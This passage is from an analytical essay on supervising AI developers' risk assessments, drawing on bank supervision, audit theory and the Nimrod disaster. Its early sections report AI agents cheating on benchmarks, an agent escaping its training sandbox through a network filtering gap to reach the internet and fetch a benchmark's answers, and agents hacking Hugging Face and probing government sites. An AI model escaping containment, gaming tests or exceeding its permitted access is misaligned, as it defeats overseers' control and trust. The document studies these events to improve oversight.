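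Detecting cheating is difficult. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable, and instead builds tasks with planted loopholes so that software can record whether a model used one. Cheating rates also depend on the instructions. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest warning cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, though four models cheated more under at least one of the warnings. Small differences between developers, such as 0.8 against 1.1 percent, probably mean little.

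A public ranking gives developers a reason to train for the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on the exact questions, but they can still train on similar ones. That is welcome if the model learns not to cheat, but if it learns to recognise situations that look like a cheating test, its score improves and its behaviour elsewhere may not. OpenAI topped this ranking less than three months after one of its agents had escaped from a restricted training environment. The two results are compatible because the agent was a research model and the ranking covers released ones, but the 0.8 percent does not measure how well OpenAI manages its training runs.

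### OpenAI's September pause

The escape of 20 September, in which an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot, is better evidence for that. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes what led up to it. The agent was supposed to find a person from biographical clues, using a stored copy of the web and no live internet. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it wrote code to query other search engines, but those requests failed. It then guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, downloaded the benchmark's questions and scoring script from the stored copy, and looked for the answer in them. The agent got out through a gap in the network's filtering of internet address lookups.

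OpenAI had written a safety case for this kind of training, so it could compare the event with its own assumptions, two of which it published. The last row of the table comes from a rule OpenAI had announced in August. According to Fortune (2026), the rule required staff to pause the run immediately if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

| What OpenAI had assumed or promised | What happened | What an examiner would ask |
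|---|---|---|
| The model could not reach the live internet | It got out through the lookup system | Who had attacked the network restrictions before the run, and by which routes? |
| Monitoring would detect an attempt that succeeded | It did, within 15 minutes | Would it also have caught a quieter attempt? |
| Staff would pause the run within 30 minutes if they could not dismiss the alert | The job ran on for two and a half hours | Had anyone rehearsed a stop, and who was allowed to order one? |

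The middle assumption held. This matters as much as the failures, because an examiner who counts only failures will learn to distrust everything equally. The stop is the most troubling part. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed as well. A drill would have exposed a slow stop without a model having to misbehave.

OpenAI also had reason to doubt its first assumption, that the model could not reach the internet. Four days before the escape, it had disclosed six other incidents, and in some of them, as early as October 2025, models had uploaded files to public websites without asking. The July attack on Hugging Face had begun when agents found a way to the internet that their developer had overlooked. Given these incidents, OpenAI should have tried to disprove the assumption before each run. This is easier to see in hindsight,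 but the July incident alone gave examiners enough reason to ask for such tests in August.

Other failures were missing from the assessment altogether. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed the new kinds of failure, such as the one with the security scanner, that led it to pause internal use of a long-running model. An examiner can usefully sort incidents by whether the developer had listed the threat and, if so, whether it had expected the safeguard to hold. This can help show whether the problem lies with the people who choose threats or the people who test safeguards.

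OpenAI's response counts in its favour. It stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, although the reward signal had correctly penalised what the model did. Other training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) counts the halt as OpenAI's second in three months. A company that assessed risk only for show would not have halted so much work, though OpenAI had also come under heavy public pressure by then.

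Incidents are seriously flawed as evidence because the developer usually finds them and decides whether to tell anyone. A company that monitors its models closely will record more incidents than a careless rival, so a regulator that marks developers down for each one would discourage monitoring. OpenAI's new procedure partly addresses this problem. Fried and Sabin write that any employee can flag a case and appeal to senior leaders if overruled, and that simple cases become public within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving other companies take longer, and no outsider checks how OpenAI sorts cases.

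An examiner can compare the developer's list with reports from elsewhere. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving AI agents, of which an AI classifier rated 121 as severe. The complaints are unverified and don't come from a random sample of users, but they can still show that customers keep meeting a kind of failure that never appears in a developer's own log. Outside researchers sometimes find specific cases too. Condon reports that Transluce traced a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education website to agents that appeared to come from OpenAI. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but an examiner with access to its logs could look for the requests.

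## Turning findings into corrections

After an examiner finds a weakness, the firm still has to correct it, which may cost money or delay a product. Bank supervisors have a series of measures for getting this done, from advice to a legally binding order. Jeremy Newell, a lawyer who has worked for banks and at the Federal Reserve, described most of them to a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell* (2023).

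| Step | What the supervisor does | What it means for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Mentions the problem in conversation or in a report | The bank should consider it but need not act |
| Finding | Requires a correction by a set date, or immediate attention if the problem is urgent | Delay can lead to something worse |
| Lower rating | Lowers the bank's confidential grade | The bank may be unable to buy other banks, open branches or start new activities |
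| Restriction | Limits growth, payouts or a line of business until the bank improves | The bank loses income |
| Formal order | Publicly orders specific changes, sometimes with a fine | Investors and customers know, and the supervisor can go to court |

The steps overlap, because a lower rating can lead to restrictions and a formal order can include them. Supervisors also use a memorandum of understanding, a confidential agreement in which the bank promises specific changes.

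Restrictions can last for years. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened accounts that customers never asked for, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. Although the bank had a strong reason to improve throughout, the Federal Reserve did not lift the limit until June 2025, more than seven years later.

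### What a finding should contain

The OCC has taught its examiners to cover five points in a finding: the concern, its cause, its consequences, the corrective action and the bank's commitment to it. The table applies them to the invented hacking test, in which a model scored 38 percent with poor tools and 61 percent with better ones. The cause in the table is new to the example.

| Point | Too vague | Usable |
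|---|---|---|
| Concern | Elicitation was not rigorous | The model had one attempt per task, 30 minutes and none of the usual software |
| Cause | Insufficient resources | The release schedule left two days for testing |
| Consequences | Risk may be understated | The developer called the risk low, but a better test put the model over the 50 percent threshold |
| Corrective action | Improve elicitation | Test with proper tools and repeated attempts, and retest earlier models that had the old settings |
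| Commitment | Management will address this | The head of evaluations will finish the retests before staff start using the next model |

Examiners can easily leave out the cause of a problem. If the developer scheduled two days for testing, new software won't help much, because the next schedule will probably allow two days as well. The corrective action should describe the result the examiner wants and leave most of the method to the developer, so that the examiner doesn't later have to judge a test they designed.

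A developer can claim to have corrected this finding when it has only rewritten its testing manual. Logs of the retests would be better evidence, and logs for the next model would be best, because they would show whether staff kept to the new method when a release date was close. The OCC has a separate status for findings that a bank has acted on without yet showing that the correction will last. Because AI developers release models often, an examiner may have to wait only a few months to see whether a correction has lasted. Without this kind of follow-up, findings can change little, as GAO found with examiners' comments on foreign lending.

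### Citigroup's capital plan

From 2011 the Federal Reserve had an unusually direct way to penalise a poor process. Each year the largest US banks submitted a capital plan, in which they projected their losses in a severe recession and said how much they wanted to pay shareholders. The Federal Reserve made its own projections. It could object to a plan because the bank would run short of capital, or because the bank's planning was poor even though it would have enough capital. If the Federal Reserve objected, the bank generally could not increase its dividends or share buybacks.

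In March 2014 the Federal Reserve objected to five banks' capital plans. Only Zions was projected to have too little capital. The other four, Citigroup and the US arms of HSBC, Royal Bank of Scotland and Santander, had enough under the projections. Citigroup wanted to buy back $6.4 billion of shares and raise its quarterly dividend from one cent to five. The Federal Reserve said that the bank could not adequately project revenue and losses for important parts of its global business, and that its hypothetical recessions did not test all of its main risks. Supervisors had already told Citigroup to fix some of these problems, and it had not made enough progress.

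Citigroup's shares fell by more than 5 percent the next day. The bank reportedly spent about $180 million preparing for the stress test in the second half of 2014 alone, and its next plan passed in March 2015. Some of that money presumably paid for better analysis and some for consultants and paperwork, and outsiders can't tell how much went to each. But a finding that had been one of many items on management's list became one of the chief executive's main concerns.

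The objection worked less well on some other banks. Santander's US subsidiary failed three years in a row, from 2014 to 2016, and Deutsche Bank's failed in 2015, 2016 and 2018. Foreign parent companies may have cared less about dividends from their US subsidiaries than Citigroup's shareholders cared about theirs.

Banks complained that they did not know what standard they had to meet. The Federal Reserve kept much of its method confidential, and banks thought its expectations rose from year to year. In 2016 GAO also recommended that the Federal Reserve disclose more about how it judged the quality of planning. Some secrecy was defensible, since a bank that knows what examiners will look for can prepare that and nothing else. Withholding the reasons for an objection that blocks billions in planned payouts is harder to defend.

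The Federal Reserve exempted smaller and simpler banks from this kind of objection in 2017, ended it for most of the others in 2019 and dropped it for the rest soon afterwards. It said that banks had become much better at planning and examiners could deal with remaining weaknesses through ordinary supervision. Tarullo, who had overseen the tests as a governor, had suggested phasing out the objection when he left in 2017. So the complaints about opacity were only part of the reason. The change also removed the fixed date each year on which a bank with a poor process would lose something it wanted, and ordinary supervision has no such date.

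### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, is an example of how slow ordinary supervision can be. Its deposits roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. Most deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they took out $42 billion, and the state regulator closed the bank the next day.

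The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank in April 2023. The table combines that review with the plans for January 2023, which come from the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rated the bank satisfactory overall and its liquidity, or ability to meet withdrawals, "strong" |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, and put off lowering the parent company's governance rating |
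| May 2022 | Issued urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's overall rating to "less than satisfactory" and rated the parent's governance deficient |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on how the bank modelled interest-rate risk |
| December 2022 | Warned senior officials that clients had moved out a net $49 billion that year and that selling bonds could mean large losses |
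| January 2023 | Planned to lower the bank's rating for sensitivity to interest rates |
| 10 March 2023 | Still had a memorandum of understanding in draft when the bank failed |

Supervisors had issued 54 findings to Silicon Valley Bank since 2019, and 31 were still open when it failed. Twelve of those called for immediate attention. The oldest, on technology, dated from June 2019. Other banks under the Federal Reserve had about ten open findings each, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

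Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, concluded that supervisors had been too slow to act. The handling of the governance rating supports his conclusion. Staff considered lowering the rating in the autumn of 2021, but another team had called the company satisfactory a few months earlier, and staff and their colleagues in Washington decided they lacked the evidence to lower it so soon. They waited for one more examination, which took until May 2022, and issued the lower rating that August. The lower rating carried a presumption of at least informal enforcement, but the draft agreement then had to pass through several offices and a state agency, and staff also considered waiting for the results of further examinations.

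Staff later told interviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more proof before acting. In 2021 they told the bank to expect a memorandum on information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. No written rule required any of this. Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* calls the review's most interesting conclusions its "most nebulous" too, which is fair, because a change in culture is hard to document. Staffing also mattered, as the number of Federal Reserve supervision staff fell by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022 while the industry's assets grew by 37 percent. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's changing risks.

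Newell thinks this diagnosis is wrong. He argues that supervisors were assertive enough, but about the wrong things. Of the 31 findings, 13 concerned information technology and security, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk, and that one was about the bank's simulations, not the bonds. He also says that such a long list, with little ranking beyond the "immediate" label, distracted managers and made it harder for examiners to press the points that mattered. Newell was speaking for himself, though he was a fellow of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. The bank agencies used similar reasoning when they set a higher threshold for findings in 2026.

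The two explanations are compatible, and each covers part of the failure. The six findings on liquidity were hardly a distraction, since the bank failed in a run, and a year of firm pressure on them might have helped. But Newell's reading explains the limits of the draft memorandum better than Barr's does. The memorandum drew on the earlier examinations of liquidity, governance and risk management. If supervisors had finished it in the autumn of 2022, the bank would have had to improve its committees and its emergency funding plans, but it could still have held the same bonds.

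A change the bank made to its model also supports Newell. In April 2022 the bank's measure of interest-rate risk was over the limit, so the bank assumed that depositors would keep their money there for longer. The measured risk fell, although the bank still held the same bonds. This is much like JPMorgan's new model ten years earlier, but here an examiner could have skipped the model and worked out what the bonds would sell for if rates rose by three percentage points. That calculation is simple, so there was little excuse for relying on the bank's process.

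The timing of findings mattered as much as their subject. By November 2022 rates had already risen, and a bank that sold its bonds then would have had to recognise the loss it was trying to avoid. The same correction would have been fairly cheap in 2021. An AI developer can fix a weak test most easily before staff have planned a launch around its result.

### Whether supervision makes banks safer

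Silicon Valley Bank is only one case of failed supervision, and supervisors' successes are usually confidential. A few studies compare many banks, mostly by finding some that received more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their risk.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) relied on the way the Federal Reserve divides its work among twelve districts. Examiners spend more time on the largest few banks in a district than on banks of the same size in districts with larger banks. Hirtle and colleagues matched the two groups and found that the banks with more attention had safer loans and steadier results, especially in downturns, and did not grow more slowly or earn less.

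In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a sudden loss of examiners. In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff quit instead of moving, and examinations dropped sharply. The associations in those states then grew faster, bought riskier assets and later failed more often than comparable ones elsewhere. The oil slump of 1986 makes the failure rates harder to compare, but it came too late to explain the jump in risk-taking.

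Both studies are good evidence that supervision reduces risk, but neither separates reviews of process from checks on loans, so they can't settle the argument between Barr and Newell. *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to separating them. During the 2016 European stress test, supervisors questioned banks about their projections, sometimes repeatedly. Participating banks later reduced their credit risk compared with other banks, and the effect was stronger where the questioning was more intrusive. Kok and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the bank already having a strong risk culture. If that holds for AI, challenging assessments would work best at developers with a strong risk culture, which need it least, and the others would need restrictions.

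### Measures for a developer

Sixteen months passed between the liquidity findings and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. A developer that replaces its best model every four months would release four models in that time. OpenAI was faster in 2026, with releases in June, July and September. A supervisor could respond to a poor risk-assessment process with several measures, and the pace of releases complicates each in a different way.

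| Measure | When it fits | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | The developer's tests can't support its conclusion | The developer may replace the model before an outside team has finished |
| Limits on internal use | Isolation or monitoring is inadequate | Much of the developer's own research may depend on the model, and outsiders can't easily see whether staff comply |
| Delayed release | Nobody can yet say whether the safeguards are good enough | Each week costs the developer a lot while its rivals keep releasing, and the model may remain in use inside the company |
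| Public notice | The developer has missed a deadline for a correction | The notice may describe a model that customers no longer use, and too much detail would help attackers |

The supervisor can avoid some of these problems by attaching a finding to the evaluation method instead of the model. In the hacking case, the finding about weak settings would still apply after the developer retired the model. Deadlines should be tied to events, such as "before the next model goes to staff", because schedules change and a fixed date like 30 June may fall two releases too late.

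Supervisors also need a measure mild enough that they will use it. Objecting to a capital plan was mild enough because a bank that lost its dividend increase could carry on with its business. Holding back a flagship model for months is closer to closing a bank, so officials would hesitate and probably ask for conclusive evidence first. A middle course is to require stricter safeguards when a developer's tests are too weak to show that a model is below a threshold. The developer would have to treat the model as above the threshold until better tests show otherwise. It could still release the model with more restrictions, and it would have a reason to finish the tests quickly.

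An automatic next step would also help prevent delay. A supervisor could announce that a second missed deadline leads to limits on internal use unless a senior official gives written reasons for an exception. But examiners may stop recording findings if each one sets off a process they can't control, so it would be sensible to reserve the rule for weaknesses in assessments that decisions about release or internal use depend on.

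### Complaints and lawsuits so far

No US supervisor has these powers over AI developers yet. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while officials verify the companies' claims. So far, however, outsiders have done much of the public checking.

The first public allegation of a breach came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks developers' safety policies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for hacking ability, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring protection against deception and sabotage by any model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the protection was necessary only for models that could also work alone for long periods, which it believed this one could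 not. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report for the same release. OpenAI also said it had no definitive test for whether a model could work alone for long periods and relied on proxies.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no public penalty over the release appears to have followed. Without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law, a supervisor could have recorded a finding that the framework was unclear about when a major safeguard applied and that the test for applying it was weak. It could then have required OpenAI to fix both before the next release.

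In September the Midas Project made a second allegation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, commits it to placing each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the safety reports for the releases of June, July and September. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed the models. According to the Midas Project, the older framework does not include an assessment of loss of control. The law allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, which an examiner could check quickly by asking for the file.

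The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies tend to set aside commitments that conflict with a release. The group looks for violations, so it is more likely to notice broken commitments than kept ones, but the two OpenAI cases at least show that a framework's wording can be hard for outsiders to enforce.

The Hugging Face attack in July exposed another limit of SB 53. The state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

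California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used his general powers instead. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reported that Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena on the company. On 16 November he sued. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. (Unfair competition law in California also covers business practices that break other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part.)

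Much of the complaint is about process. Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its containment was inadequate, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. He says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI answered that every major developer faces the same challenge, and that it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards, and cooperated with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

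The dispute over documents shows that an investigator has less access than a bank examiner. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A bank examiner could have read the incident log before the attack. Four months passed before Bonta sued, and OpenAI released Astra in that time.

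Other cases are further from process review. Four nonprofits sued five developers on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same unfair competition law and cites incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm to people who used ChatGPT. Florida, the first of them, claims that the company ignored internal and external safety warnings, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. If the parties in that case exchange evidence, Florida's lawyers may be able to read the warnings and see who answered them, information an examiner would have asked for before the release.

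## Keeping the review from becoming paperwork

Suppose the developer in the hacking case fixes its weak tests, and the examiner wants some assurance that it will test the next model properly too. The developer designs a two-page form for recording the tools, time limits and number of attempts in each test. The head of evaluations fills in the first form and lengthens two tests in the process. By the fourth model, a compliance officer fills in the form from a list of standard settings, the evaluators never see it, and the examiner only checks that no box is empty. The form no longer shows how hard anyone tried in the tests, even though nobody has lied or broken a rule.

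### How a review hardens

A review can become paperwork through steps that are each sensible. This starts because documents are easier to check than judgement. An examiner can confirm in a minute that a form exists and is dated and signed. Deciding whether 30 minutes was long enough for a hacking task takes an expert, and a second expert may disagree.

Examiners also have to defend what they write. The firm's lawyers may contest a finding, a superior may want it softened, and after a disaster investigators will ask why the examiner missed something. An examiner can defend "the file contains no record of the time limit" to all of them, but may not be able to defend "the time limit was too short." GAO's 1982 advice that examiners document more was fair, but an examiner who expects to be audited on documentation has a reason to spend the afternoon completing the file instead of questioning one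 more analyst.

Firms then hire people to supply what examiners ask for. These people are good at producing complete, consistent files on time, but they often don't run the tests that the files describe. This arrangement suits everyone because it lets the evaluators work without interruption.

Eventually, people treat the file as a substitute for the work it documents. Senior managers read that all 40 items are complete and assume that the risk is under control. The next examiner starts from the previous file and looks for changes. New employees learn to judge an assessment by whether it passes.

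Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described much of this in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, where auditors could seldom judge the medicine or the teaching. They examined the organisation's own systems of control instead, and organisations rearranged themselves so that there was something to audit. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. An organisation may set up a department that satisfies the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, which he called decoupling. The developer's form is an example. The audit may also change the work itself, which he called colonisation, as when staff drop whatever they can't document. This would happen to an evaluation team that stopped trying unusual attacks because the form had no box for them.

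Paperwork also accumulates. Safety researchers use the term "safety clutter" for procedures and documents kept in the name of safety that make nobody safer. Some duplicate each other, and others began as a response to one hazard and now apply everywhere. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports on a study of building work, which found that requirements were easy to add after an accident or under outside pressure but hard to remove. One safety coordinator said of a generic, outdated policy, "It is still there, but it does not match what we actually do now." The study also found clutter based on mistaken assumptions, such as that the rate of all recorded injuries is a reliable guide to the risk of serious ones.

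AI developers' risk assessments could grow in the same way. After each incident, someone will propose a new section, and no official wants to be blamed for removing a section if another incident follows.

### Evidence that planning laws can work

If reviews always became paperwork, laws that require only planning would achieve nothing. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested this using laws on toxic chemicals that 14 US states adopted in the 1990s. These laws made factories review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk.

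Bennear followed just over 31,000 factories across the country and compared changes at those under the new planning laws with changes at the others, because pollution might have been falling everywhere regardless of the laws. Factories under the laws cut their total releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by changing a process to produce less waste.

The result is encouraging for process review because the law required so little, but it has two weaknesses. States that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect pollution, and the figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, to which factories report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of the same kind of programme, notes that better monitoring by regulators can raise or lower reported releases, depending on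 whether the regulators can verify the reports. A fall in reported releases is therefore stronger evidence where somebody can check it at the factory.

Such laws probably also do most of their good early. When a factory first has to write a plan, its managers may notice leaks and wasteful habits that nobody had looked for. By the tenth plan, managers have less to find and can reuse much of what they wrote the last time. A regulator that measured its success only in the first few years could easily miss the decline.

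Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, drew on a workshop that considered four empirical studies of such strategies. They found that the strategies can improve firms' performance, but thought the gains too small or unreliable for society to depend on them as its main form of environmental protection. Research on paper mills in four countries, which Robert Kagan presented at the workshop, may partly explain why. Kagan sorted the firms' managers by attitude, from "true believers", who looked for ways to do better than the law required, to "laggards", who resisted even their basic obligations. A planning law imposes the same requirement on all of them. A true believer's plan and a laggard's plan may have the same headings, and an examiner who reads only the plans will have trouble telling them apart.

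### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded six minutes after the first warning, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling, run into a bay in the fuselage and touched a very hot air duct. A year earlier, three organisations had finished a safety case meant to find dangers like this.

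The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) traces the aircraft's flaws to design changes over several decades, and much of it concerns the safety case. According to its summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

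BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and the fire hazard at the hot duct was in both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team later classified the fire hazard as "tolerable".

Much of what the safety case did contain was false. The table draws on MOD's *MASSC*, an official manual that uses the Nimrod to teach how safety cases go wrong.

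| Claim in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system for detecting and suppressing fires protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout a flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the ducts had none |
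| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

People who flew or repaired the aircraft could have corrected several of these claims, but few knew the safety case existed. It could be read in full on only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

The project team and QinetiQ could each have stopped it. The project team put a fairly junior person in charge without proper supervision, did not read BAE's reports carefully and did not follow its own safety plan. QinetiQ sent someone to the critical meeting who did not know enough about the work, and later signed off the safety case without reading any of BAE's reports. Each approval made it easier to give the next. Everyone also tended to assume that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as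 a record of something they already knew.

Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. That is easier to believe now that everybody knows which hazard mattered. But someone could have checked the claims in the table without any foresight, for example by walking to the aircraft and looking for the fire suppression system.

The review covers one disaster, so it can't show how often safety cases fail, and nobody counts the accidents they prevent. But the faults also appeared outside the armed forces. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave recalled evidence from an inquiry into a London rail crash that happened a few years before the Nimrod was lost. A former railways inspector had told the inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked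 whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. He also wanted them written in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment.

Frontier developers mostly write their own assessments, so they avoid one of the Nimrod's problems, but they are more exposed to another, the assumption that a system is safe anyway. A developer that has released ten models without a catastrophe will find it natural to treat the eleventh assessment as a record of something it already knows, even if the new model can do things the others couldn't.

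### The Federal Reserve's attempt at a cure

The Federal Reserve has made the largest recent effort to get supervisors away from paperwork. *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025), issued on 29 October 2025, told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not be distracted by "processes, procedures, and documentation" that posed no such risk. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced that memo on 21 April 2026, four days after SR 26-2 loosened the guidance on bank models.

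| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When to issue a finding about a bank's safety | Mainly for weaknesses that could materially affect its finances, with a stricter standard to follow | Only if the weakness, left alone, would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to its finances, or has already done significant harm |
| Who checks that the bank has corrected it | Internal audit, if that department has a satisfactory rating | Internal audit, if the examiner has assessed its check and found it satisfactory |
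| Whether the correction lasts | Close the finding first and monitor afterwards | Close the finding without testing this, and issue a new one if the problem returns |
| Comparing one practice across large banks | Only if a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs | The same |
| Weaknesses the bank finds itself | No special treatment | Normally a non-binding observation, if the bank promptly starts a reasonable correction |

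The threshold for formal enforcement is even higher. Unless a bank has already suffered such harm, supervisors must conclude that its conduct would create an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, meaning substantially more than significant. The vice chair for supervision can grant exceptions to both standards.

The Federal Reserve's argument for this approach is that supervisors will act earlier on the largest threats if they spend less time on everything else. The case of Silicon Valley Bank gives this some support, because only one of the bank's many open supervisory findings was about interest-rate risk.

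Some of the changes directly counter this hardening. An examiner now has to describe each deficiency plainly enough that a typical bank employee can tell what is wrong and what its absence would look like. "Elicitation was not rigorous" would be too vague. The treatment of weaknesses that banks find themselves is also sensible, because a bank that expects a formal finding for every weakness it admits will admit fewer. When examiners compare banks, they should now measure each against the official standard rather than the best bank in the group, which partly addresses the old complaint that expectations rose every year.

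The most serious objection is about timing. A weak process does its damage by hiding a risk, and while the risk is hidden, an examiner will struggle to show that significant harm is likely. The standard is easiest to meet once the losses are visible, when correcting the process no longer helps much. Guynn and Williams reduce this problem by asking only for a good-faith estimate with enough evidence to be plausible, but the examiner still has to produce a probability for something the bank has failed to measure.

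Relying on internal audit saves duplicated work. The April version is better than the first because a good audit department can still check a particular correction badly. But relying on internal audit is still risky where the auditors share the firm's assumptions. Supervisors issued an urgent finding about Silicon Valley Bank's internal audit ten months before the bank failed. QinetiQ was supposed to be independent of both BAE and the ministry, but anyone who relied on its signature learned nothing about the aircraft.

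Closing a finding before anyone knows whether the correction will last spares a bank from years under a finding it has already dealt with. But if a new procedure works in March and staff abandon it in September, examiners have to notice, gather evidence and start again. By then, the people who understood the original problem may have changed jobs. With fewer comparisons across banks, examiners will also be less likely to spot an estimate that looks reasonable alone but not beside a competitor's.

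The April memo encourages banks to report supervisors who don't follow the principles, but creates no similar channel for reporting an examiner who let a serious weakness pass. Examiners already ask for what they can defend. Now they also have to defend their estimates of probability and harm, so some of the paperwork may move from the bank's files to the supervisor's.

### The harm threshold applied to AI

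An AI regulator could not adopt the Federal Reserve's standard word for word, because that standard concerns harm to the bank's own finances. Guynn and Williams give two examples of harm that would clearly be significant, a loss that leaves the bank with less capital than regulators expect of a healthy bank and a large outflow of cash within a short time. A developer whose model helped someone make a pathogen might still have plenty of cash. The regulator would have to count harm to the public, for which it has no measure equivalent to a capital ratio.

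Even with that change, the standard would work badly for rare catastrophes, because it sets separate thresholds for probability and harm. A weakness with a 20 percent chance of causing $100 million of damage has an expected damage of $20 million, while one with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion has an expected damage of $100 million. Many officials would call a 20 percent chance significant and a 1-in-1,000 chance insignificant, so they would issue a finding for the first weakness and only an observation for the second, even though its expected damage is five times as large. Multiplying probability by harm avoids this, but the result then depends on whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, which officials can't determine from the record of past catastrophes.

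The hacking case shows a further problem. Before the developer repeated the test, nobody could have shown that significant harm was probable, only that the test was too weak to tell. Under the Federal Reserve's standard, the examiner would have needed the result of the second test in order to require the second test. (The other route, showing that significant harm has already happened, is no use for a danger without precedent.)

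If a regulator relaxed the standard to accept any plausible story of catastrophe, the long lists of minor findings would come back, because a determined examiner can connect almost any gap in a file to a catastrophe in four or five steps.

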